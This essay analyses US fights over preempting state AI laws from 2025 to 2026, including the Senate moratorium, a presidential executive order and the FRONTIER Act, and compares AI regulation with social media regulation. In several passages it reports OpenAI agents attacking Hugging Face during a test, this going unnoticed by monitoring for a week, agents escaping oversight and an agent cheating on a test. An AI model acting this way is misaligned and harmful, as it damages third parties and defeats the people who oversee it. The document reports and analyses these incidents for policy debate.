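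In the Senate, a budget bill needs only a simple majority, but every part of it has to concern money. Cruz therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants. A state that took a share of a new $500 million fund would have to stop enforcing its AI laws, and Encode AI (2025) warned that the state would also risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme. On 27 June the same four groups sent a second letter, with more than 140 signatories. Encode was the only well-known AI safety group that signed.

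Marsha Blackburn changed her position twice in three days. She had opposed the ban at a press briefing on 18 June, and on 28 June she publicly shared the coalition's letter. The next day she and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of singers.

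The exemption protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On 30 June more than 130 organisations, now including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute, replied that a law written to deal with AI burdens AI by design. A law that stops chatbots from flirting with children, for example, burdens only chatbots. Common Sense Media had worked with both senators on children's safety for years, but its chief executive, James Steyer, complained that they had written the text "without our input" (Common Sense Media (2025)).

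That evening Blackburn dropped the compromise and joined Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July. Even Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the budget bill itself, cast the only vote against it.

### Why the moratorium failed

The contest was closer than the final vote suggests. Steyer said afterwards that the ban had seemed likely to survive just hours before the vote. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, only four Republicans had to join them. News From The States expected Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson to oppose the ban, and Blackburn could be the fourth. Once Cruz was going to lose, his colleagues had little reason to go on record supporting an unpopular measure.

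Much of the explanation therefore depends on why Blackburn changed her mind, and the evidence is incomplete. She called the compromise "unacceptable" because it did not let states protect children as far as the Kids Online Safety Act would, News From The States reported. That was close to the coalition's own argument. But when Politico asked her why the deal had collapsed, she did not explain, according to StateScoop. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) gave musicians and conservatives as much attention as children, and cited the opposition of 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

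Those officials and the musicians probably mattered at least as much as the letters. Country music is a major industry in Blackburn's state. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led the Republican governors. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral (Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*). The Democrats needed little persuading. These people could reach Republicans whom Public Citizen or Encode could not.

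The coalition helped organise some of this opposition, however. State legislators from all 50 states sent Congress a letter against the ban, and *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode, Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the groups that organised it. The coalition's signatories also included conservative organisations such as the Institute for Family Studies and the Minnesota Family Council.

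The coalition's most distinctive contribution was probably its speed. Blackburn and Cruz released their compromise late on a Sunday, and by Monday the coalition had explained to senators and reporters why the exemption for children might not work. Without that explanation, Blackburn could have presented the deal as a victory for child safety. The coalition made the compromise much harder to defend, though it could not have defeated the ban by itself.

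### The executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some leftover broadband money to states with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous".

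The order directed White House officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety. This was the order's only exception for child safety laws. The task force could still sue over them, and a state that passed one could still lose its broadband money.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argued at the time. The task force has to persuade a court to strike down each law. The administration can also press state legislators directly, as it did in Utah.

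Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google salesman, wrote a bill that combined the two networks' demands. It would have required developers of the largest models to publish a public safety plan. They would also have had to publish a child protection plan if their chatbots had at least a million monthly users and minors could be expected to use them. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate despite its child protection requirement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, and he plans to bring the bill back.

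### State laws for frontier models

Fiefia's bill resembled a group of state laws that AI safety advocates had been working on since 2024. The first major attempt, California's SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue if a model caused a disaster. Encode co-sponsored the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

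Accountable Tech, which had spent years criticising social media companies, supported SB 1047. Its policy director, Kaili Lambe, told The Hill that the bill put safeguards on some of the "biggest and scariest unknown potential uses of AI" (Accountable Tech's *Newsom throws AI regulation fight into uncertainty with veto* (2024)). Lambe was worried about harm that had not happened yet, whereas the movement usually started from harm that victims had already suffered.

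In June 2025, during the moratorium fight, the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, published the "OpenAI Files". The website collects reporting, documents and statements by former employees about OpenAI's leadership, safety practices and plans to become more commercial. Most of the material was already public, so it added far less evidence than Haugen's documents had. But it presented the concerns of AI safety researchers in a form the movement knew well, a dossier on a company that had broken its promises.

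Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, that September. It requires large developers to follow the risk plans they publish and report serious incidents to the state, but it sets no safety standard for their models and drops SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and Illinois legislators passed a frontier bill, SB 315, in 2026. On 3 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, the three laws' main sponsors issued a joint statement calling the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)).

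### The FRONTIER Act

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had helped campaigners fight the moratorium. In spring 2026 she was negotiating with Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the push for preemption in the House. On 21 May, more than 40 organisations asked her to leave the negotiations. In a letter published by Tech Oversight Project (2026), they reminded her that "survivor parents" and children's groups had trusted her for years. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed it alongside Parents RISE! and Fairplay.

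Trahan and Obernolte released their draft, the Great American AI Act, two weeks later. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

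The best argument against the draft was that development and use are hard to separate. If a state forbids chatbots to explain how to build a bioweapon, a company has to train its model to refuse, and training is development. The company could therefore claim that the federal law overrode the state's rule. A coalition of unions, artists and children's groups made this case in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The coalition added that companies would not need to win in court, because an attorney general with a small budget might drop a case rather than fight for years. Courts could reject such claims, but that would take too long for a law lasting only three years.

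The sponsors narrowed the bill over seven weeks and introduced the safety part separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and larger companies have more duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and pay for an independent audit every year. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary could then suspend work on a model, its release or its use inside the company. A first order would last up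 to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding.

Unlike KOSA or California's chatbot law, the bill would cover unreleased models. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, because the bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident. But the attack might not have justified an emergency order, since the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is almost the same as SB 53's. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a developer had reduced a model's risk enough for its benefits to outweigh it, and researchers have no agreed way to measure either the risk or the benefits.

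The bill would still have overridden part of state law. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do. States would have kept their laws protecting minors.

Many AI safety advocates welcomed this bargain. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was "meaningfully better" than the draft. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, included their praise but did not quote Common Sense Media, Fairplay or the Young People's Alliance. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, backed the bill. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until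 their federal replacements were ready. Carson's group considered the bill an improvement but said it still needed "critical changes".

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a new summary that replaced the clause with floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

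| Proposal | What it would stop states from doing | Child safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Enforcing AI laws for ten years | Blocked |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Enforcing AI laws for five years if they took new broadband money | Exempt unless they burdened AI too much |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Regulating the development of models for three years | Safe only if they counted as rules on use |
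| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Exempt |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Keeping weaker rules than the federal ones | Exempt under the July bill |

Under a federal floor, someone must still decide whether a state's law protects people more than the federal one. Suppose a state gave developers 15 days to report an incident but published the report, while the federal law required a confidential report within three days. A company could ask a court to declare the state's law weaker because its deadline is longer. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it is unclear who would settle such questions.

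Industry objects instead that a floor leaves the patchwork of state laws in place. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of the money is extra tax from faster adoption of AI. The cost to small companies is a more convincing objection. Matt Schruers, the association's head, argued in December that some might leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That objection matters less for frontier laws, which are similar to one another and apply to only a few very large developers.

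### The letter of 16 September

Before Trahan changed her bill, some of the movement's organisations had gone beyond defending state laws. On 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they said that the most advanced AI systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Issue One and the Tech Oversight Project signed it with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation. The individuals included Daniel Kokotajlo and Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

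The signatories' main demand was that the government, not AI companies, set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also wanted mandatory independent evaluations of models and of how companies develop them, starting before release because companies use models internally first. They wanted Congress to set strong minimum standards and let states go further. They described these demands as the least a federal law should include, and mentioned whistleblower protection and rules for children's chatbots as further measures.

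The FRONTIER Act would have met part of this list. It required audits, and the largest developers would have had outside verifiers. But under the July version, developers would still have written their own safety plans, subject to minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, and states would have lost some of their powers.

The letter's signatories repeated the movement's old argument that experience had shown "time and again" that tech companies cannot set their own rules. They added a new claim about existential risk, citing agents that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. The summer's incidents are good evidence for compulsory outside testing but much weaker evidence that humanity's existence is at risk. The signatories did not ask Congress to pause or slow development, though an existential risk might seem to call for that. A more modest request was probably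 easier for a children's charity to sign.

A week earlier, 28 groups had asked Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. The signatories of that letter, also published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group. They could ask to see the rules without agreeing about the danger. Design It For Us and the Tech Oversight Project signed both letters.

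### Who signed, and who did not

The table below is this reference's own count from the letters' signature lists. The June 2025 entries cover the letters of both 27 and 30 June, and the table leaves out groups that signed only those letters. Sorting the groups by origin took some judgement, and a few signed under slightly different names.

| Letters signed | Social media and children's safety groups | AI safety and AI policy groups | Other groups |
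|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, February 2026 and September 2026 | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Issue One, Tech Oversight Project | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Future of Life Institute | Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen |
| February and September 2026 | None | Alliance for Secure AI | Common Cause |
| June 2025 and September 2026 | None | None | Consumer Reports, Demand Progress, Economic Security Project Action |
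| September 2026 only | None | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project | CommonDefense.us, Public Knowledge |
| June 2025 and February 2026, but not September | Fairplay, ParentsSOS, Young People's Alliance, Alexander Neville Foundation, Becca Schmill Foundation, Better Tech Project, Carson J. Bride Effect, Devin J Norring Foundation, Just Love Worldwide, Lynn's Warriors, Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, Protect Young Eyes | Transparency Coalition | Center for Justice & Democracy |
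| February 2026 only | Center for Countering Digital Hate, Center for Online Safety, The Oversight Lab | None | Oxfam America, Stand.earth |

Social media and children's safety groups made up 19 of the 30 signatories in February, when the subject was preemption and Section 230, but four of 20 in September, when the subject was catastrophic risk. Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, which had led the moratorium campaign, did not sign in September. Neither did ParentsSOS or any of the foundations named after children who died. The number of AI safety and AI policy groups that signed rose from five to eight.

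The Center for Humane Technology is also missing from the two later letters, although it signed both June 2025 letters and Harris and Raskin had been warning about extinction since 2023. Accountable Tech's absence is easier to explain, because Design It For Us had taken over from it.

A few professional policy organisations adopted the AI safety groups' view of the danger, but most of the children's safety groups that signed in February did not join them, which limits what campaigners can say about the alliance. A group's absence from the list does not prove that it disagreed. The organisers may not have asked everyone, and a small foundation run by a grieving family may not feel able to judge claims about frontier models.

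### What each side brought

Parents gave the alliance a credibility in Congress that AI researchers lacked. Megan Garcia, who wrote a letter against the moratorium, could describe a product that had harmed her son, while researchers could only describe what a future model might do. In a notice on 30 June 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation offered to put reporters in touch with "the many parent survivors" who opposed the moratorium (MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium*). The children's groups also had members across the country. In less than a month, Common Sense Media and its partners collected more than 60,000 names for a petition against the moratorium.

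AI safety groups had technical staff who could explain what an evaluation measures or why a safeguard failed, and they had money for campaigns. Americans for Responsible Innovation used paid advertisements in Massachusetts to ask Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. On the social media accountability side, Common Sense Media had also spent millions on campaigns, long before it worried about frontier AI.

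Both networks needed money because the industry had more. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by people at OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had received over $50 million by April 2026, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project and 13 children's safety, disability rights, watchdog and AI safety groups asked Democrats to reject the fund's endorsements.

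Polling suggests children's safety was also the easier subject to campaign on. In Trahan's district, 71 percent of likely voters opposed weakening Massachusetts's chatbot laws, and 63 percent opposed weakening laws on catastrophic risk (Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026)). In Obernolte's district the figures were 58 and 56 percent, too close to show a clear difference. An opponent of the bill commissioned both polls, so they may overstate opposition, but that should matter less for the comparison between the two subjects.

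AI safety groups have supported the social media accountability movement in return. For example, the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the People-First Chatbot Act in July 2026, alongside Common Sense Media and the Becca Schmill Foundation (Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

### Deals that could divide the alliance

Some AI safety advocates never shared the parents' priorities. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong praised Blackburn's reasoning about the moratorium but complained that she was, as always, focusing on "the wrong threats", such as child safety. He also thought the compromise she had briefly accepted would have blocked every state law that mattered for catastrophic risk.

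A deal like that compromise could split the alliance, because it tried to exempt children's laws from preemption but not frontier laws. Trump's order asked for a federal law with the same exemption. Blackburn had never opposed preemption in principle. She wanted states to keep their powers until Congress passed laws such as KOSA, and in 2026 she proposed a single federal rulebook for AI that includes KOSA and a ban on companion chatbots for minors. If a bill like that offered little on catastrophic risk, parents would get most of what they had fought for since 2022, and AI safety groups would lose their state laws.

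The original FRONTIER Act would have divided the alliance the opposite way. AI safety groups would have given up some state powers in exchange for federal audits and emergency orders, which are stronger than anything in SB 53. Many of them could accept this because a catastrophe would cross state lines and a federal regulator can hire more experts than Utah can. Even Fiefia, who wrote Utah's frontier bill, said in December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risk and that states should keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

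Children's groups would have lost little directly from that bill, which left their laws alone. They still had reason to be wary, since they had seen in June 2025 how easily a qualifying phrase could undo an exemption. They could also lose allies, because AI safety groups that got their federal law would have less reason to spend money and staff on the next fight over chatbots.

The networks had already reacted differently to the June draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said he appreciated the attempt but thought states should continue to lead. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it traded away children's protections "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But their positions overlapped, since Steinhauser's group and Common Sense Media both signed the coalition letter against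 the draft, and Carson attacked the draft as fiercely as Haworth did.

Floor preemption would remove most of this conflict, because neither network would have to give up a strong state law to get a federal one. But companies would lose most of what they hoped to gain from a federal law. They accepted the idea of audits partly in return for a single set of rules, and without that they have more reason to fight the bill. Trump would also have to sign the bill, and his administration has tried to override state AI laws since 2025.

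## How far AI resembles social media as a problem for regulators

The groups in the alliance disagree about which AI laws matter most, but nearly all of them argue from the same history. Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves, people were hurt, and campaigners say it must not make that mistake again. Some former platform employees agree. Evins (2025), who worked on public policy at Twitter and Meta, wrote "We're doing it again" in *I had a front-row seat to the social media revolution*. Tom Siegel founded Google's trust and safety team and now runs a youth AI safety institute at Common Sense Media. In September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down because the industry was repeating its errors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children* (2026).

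This argument assumes that regulators failed with social media and that AI is similar enough for the lessons to apply, but both assumptions are open to doubt.

### What scholars and practitioners recommend

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders list five features that AI shares with social media. They expected companies to put advertising into chatbot conversations, where users would struggle to tell honest advice from paid recommendations. Advertising would also give companies a reason to collect more personal information. AI makes false stories cheaper to produce and spread. An assistant that has all of a user's personal information is as hard to leave as a social network where all her friends are. A few companies come to dominate the market and use their wealth to block laws.

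Schneier and Sanders consider antitrust law the government's strongest tool. They would also limit advertising by AI companies, help users take their data to a competitor, and have governments build AI tools. These remedies suit a chatbot funded by advertising. For frontier models, antitrust could do harm, because more companies would make the race that Tristan Harris describes harder to slow. Schneier and Sanders only briefly mention the proposal that would help most with frontier AI, which is to make companies disclose which new models they are training.

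*On moving fast and breaking things.. again* (Napoli and Adi, 2025) focuses on regulators' mistakes rather than products' features. Governments treated innovation as the guiding principle of social media policy, trusted companies to regulate themselves, and had no regulator dedicated to the industry. They can repeat these mistakes whether or not a chatbot resembles a news feed, so this version of the lesson is the easiest to apply to frontier AI. The United States still has no dedicated AI regulator, and under California's SB 53 developers follow risk plans they write themselves.

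In the most systematic comparison, *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024), the communication researcher Ruth Appel compared generative AI and social media on 21 features and found that they share 12. For example, both record what users do and adapt to them, and in both it is hard to see how the software reaches its decisions. In the version published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, she recommended that companies counter bias and the perception of bias, invest in safety teams for problems such as young people's well-being, fund social science research on their products, and hire people who understand the countries they serve.

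Appel's most practical advice is about access for researchers. Social media companies offered data to outside researchers but often made it hard to use or withdrew it later. She wants AI companies to provide enough staff and money, permission to publish, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

Counting shared features doesn't show which ones matter, however. Appel lists AI's general usefulness as one of nine differences, but it's the main reason people worry about frontier models, since a system that can write any program can also write one that breaks into a hospital's computers. She concludes that the differences are mostly ones of degree. That is reasonable for her subject, how companies control the content users see, but much less convincing for agents that act on their own.

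Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok and is now a fellow at a French AI safety centre, takes more account of such agents. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025) draws five lessons from the public backlash against technology companies in the late 2010s. Safety teams need experts on people as well as engineers, and the communities most at risk should help design products. Companies should assess dangers before they build a product, publish their test results, including failures, and prepare to detect harm that nobody predicted.

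Vykhrest points out that platforms took years to learn to work together. They had no formal way to share information about terrorist material until they set up a joint database, long after the Islamic State had begun posting. AI companies could start sharing warnings now. She accepts that frontier models raise new technical problems because they "actively generate, decide and act", and she doesn't claim that her profession has solved them.

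Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, make a narrower case in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*. They contrast Meta's roughly 80 pages of rules for social media with its chatbot policy of just over three pages. They want users to be able to challenge a false or harmful answer and, in severe cases, reach a human. This would help a builder whom a chatbot calls a thief, but not Hugging Face, which was attacked by agents it had never used.

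### What counted as proof for social media

Researchers have argued for years about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that it does in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), blaming smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, wrote in a review of the book for *Nature* that science did not support this claim. She pointed out that teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more, which would also produce a correlation between social media use and poor mental health.

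The two sides also disagree about the size of the correlation. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, which makes screen time almost useless for predicting how a teenager feels. Haidt objected that this figure combined social media with other technology and girls with boys. For girls who use social media, he puts the correlation with poor mental health at about 0.15 to 0.20. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so his figures imply 2 to 4 percent, up to ten times as much as Orben and Przybylski found.

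Experiments can separate cause from correlation, but they have not settled the argument. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and reported in 2020 that their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Haidt replies that a teenager who quits alone still has friends who are online, so such experiments miss what social media does to a whole group. Luca Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by studying how Facebook spread from one American college to the next in its early years. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. But these were college students using a much simpler Facebook, years before Instagram existed.

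In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues asked more than 120 researchers to judge the field's main claims. Most agreed that young people's mental health had declined in several Western countries and that heavy use of phones and social media was correlated with various problems, but considered the causal evidence limited.

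Courts and governments acted despite the scientific dispute. Australia barred children under 16 from major platforms in December 2025, and the Los Angeles jury needed to decide only whether two apps had been a substantial factor in harming one woman. Campaigners therefore have a good argument against waiting for scientists to agree. But the dispute also weakens their account of social media's history, because if Odgers is right, Congress's failure to regulate did less damage to teenagers' mental health than they say.

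Researchers cannot study a catastrophe caused by AI the way they study the harms of social media, because they have no past disasters to survey and nobody would cause one as an experiment. If legislators demanded the kind of proof they sought about Instagram, they could get it only after people had died.

The best reply is that governments often base regulation on other kinds of evidence. A carmaker can crash a car with dummies inside before anyone drives it, and a developer can test whether a model will help with a weapon or try to escape. These tests show what a model can do and sometimes what it tends to do, but not how often it will cause a disaster in use. Testing frontier models can also be dangerous in a way that crash tests are not. During one test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

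### Nearly 17 doublings

Even the successful campaign against Meta took about five years to get from disclosure to settlement. The Wall Street Journal began publishing Haugen's documents in September 2021. According to National Law Review, 29 states sued Meta in 2023 and settled in August 2026.

AI models can change a great deal in that time. METR measures them by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its "time horizon" is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Five years is 60 months, so the number of doublings would be

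60 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 16.7,

and 2 to the power of 16.7 is about 100,000. A model that could do one-hour tasks when the first documents appeared would be followed, by the time of the settlement, by one that could do tasks of 100,000 hours. That is about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

The calculation illustrates how slow the legal process is and is not a forecast. Nobody knows whether the trend will last five years, and nobody could test a model on a task that takes a person 50 years. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,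 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Results on test problems may also exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is far messier than METR's tasks and that progress on it is slower. OpenAI's figures give him some support. *Research acceleration* estimated that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR had found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. But the agents' success rate had doubled since March, when it was 23 percent.

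The comparison with the courts doesn't depend on the exact rate. If task length doubled only a third as fast as METR estimates, it would still grow nearly fiftyfold in five years. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI settled after 15 months, which is quick for such a case, but at METR's rate task length doubles about four times in that period. A law for frontier AI therefore needs a way to change its tests and thresholds without a new vote in Congress, where KOSA has been stuck since 2022.

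### Many small harms or one disaster

Suppose a feature on a social network raised the share of teenagers with depression from 10 percent to 11 percent. Among 20 million teenagers there would be 200,000 more cases, though no doctor could tell which of the 2.2 million depressed teenagers the feature had affected. But regulators could discover the problem by comparing places or years, then make the company remove the feature. Teenagers would suffer in the meantime, but the government could still correct its mistake.

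Regulators might not be able to make such corrections after a catastrophe. If criminals used a model to cause an epidemic, regulators would learn that the safeguards were too weak when it was too late to strengthen them. Lawsuits would not help much either, because the losses could far exceed the developer's assets. Regulators would have to act on the risk of a disaster, and experts disagree about how large that risk is.

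The contrast with social media is less sharp than it looks, because frontier models also cause smaller harms, such as frauds and break-ins, and large accidents often follow smaller failures. If every developer reported its failures, as OpenAI did to California's attorney general, a regulator could see which safeguards fail most often, much as a transport ministry learns from minor crashes at a junction.

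Such records include only the failures somebody noticed, and OpenAI's monitoring missed its agents' attack for about a week. Small failures may also have different causes from a catastrophe. Regulators may learn little about how a terrorist would misuse a model from an agent that cheats on a test.

### Harm before release

Facebook's ranking software could not harm users until the company released it. An AI company, however, can run a powerful model internally for months, and during that time the model can do damage or speed up the development of a more dangerous one.

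METR studied this kind of use at Anthropic over 11 weeks in 2026 and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Human researchers still directed the work, mostly using the models as assistants.

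METR estimated the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. This worries people, she explains, because if each model helps to build the next one sooner, the company has less time to check that a model is safe before using it. A law that first applies when a product goes on sale would come too late, because the company would already be using the model.

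Defenders of the comparison can answer that governments regulate dangerous work as well as dangerous products. American laboratories that keep anthrax must register with the government, even if they sell nothing. Haugen's central demand, that outsiders be able to look inside Facebook, applies at least as well to a company with unreleased models. OpenAI itself wants the law to make AI labs report signs that AI is speeding up their research. The lessons about disclosure therefore apply to AI that companies use internally.

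### What outsiders can safely read

Haugen's documents contained little that would help someone harm a teenager. Reporters had to protect people's privacy, but they could publish the company's findings. A report on a frontier model, however, may explain how to defeat its safeguards or how the model helped with a weapon. Even details of how a company trained its model might help a less careful competitor catch up.

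Anthropic gave this last reason when it removed material from METR's public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to tell readers where its findings depended on redacted information. Rodriguez notes that the public still has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

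Confidential inspection can solve part of this problem. Under the Meta settlement, the independent auditor can speak directly to the attorneys general, so the states can act on findings that never become public. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would work similarly. Vykhrest also favours limits on what companies publish about their models' vulnerabilities.

But a company can call information dangerous when it is mainly embarrassing or commercially valuable. Anthropic's stated reason does not show how much of the redaction was for safety, because details that could help other developers are also its trade secrets. The inspector should have the final say on what to withhold, which METR did not have because it was working at Anthropic's invitation.

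Secrecy also makes public pressure harder to build. Parents and reporters turned Haugen's findings into a national campaign because they could read and quote them. They could not do that with a confidential report to the Commerce Department, so campaigners would have to trust officials more than they ever did over social media.

### Rivalry between countries

Australia's age limit protects Australian children even if no other country adopts one. A country that slows AI development gets much less protection if others continue, and it may also fear losing military or economic power. This is the strongest form of the argument that Ted Cruz and other opponents of AI laws make about China.

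Opponents of regulating social media also cited competition with other countries. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned that if the United States broke up its technology companies, Chinese ones would take their place. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's American business, which showed that it could regulate a foreign platform. But while a government can keep a foreign app out of its country's app stores, it cannot keep out an attack by a foreign AI agent or a disease designed with a foreign model.

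Rivalry between companies may be easier to manage than rivalry between countries. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown by frontier labs worldwide. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed. So leading developers may accept a common limit even if their government does not impose one.

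Rivalry between countries is a better argument against slowing AI development than against other safety rules. A country gains from securing its own laboratories whatever its rivals do, because good security makes its models harder to steal. Hugging Face would have been safer if OpenAI had confined its agents properly, even if no Chinese company had done the same. Audits and tests take some time, but they may save a developer from an expensive accident.

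### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Until July 2026, campaigners who warned about loss of control mostly had to describe experiments and future models. After that, they could point to a specific attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No one seriously disputes that the attack happened, whereas psychologists still argue about Instagram's effects after more than a decade. Within three months, attorneys general had cited the attack in lawsuits, and children's groups had cited the summer's incidents in a letter about existential risk.

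By OpenAI's count, its staff also spent 77 percent more weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January. This work grew much faster after the attack, but it was already increasing before then, so the attack cannot explain the whole rise.

These incidents make frontier AI more like social media as a political problem, because legislators can investigate something that has happened. But for AI to cause mass deaths, rather than the theft of a few code repositories, would take far more capable models, worse safeguards or a person who wanted to cause those deaths.

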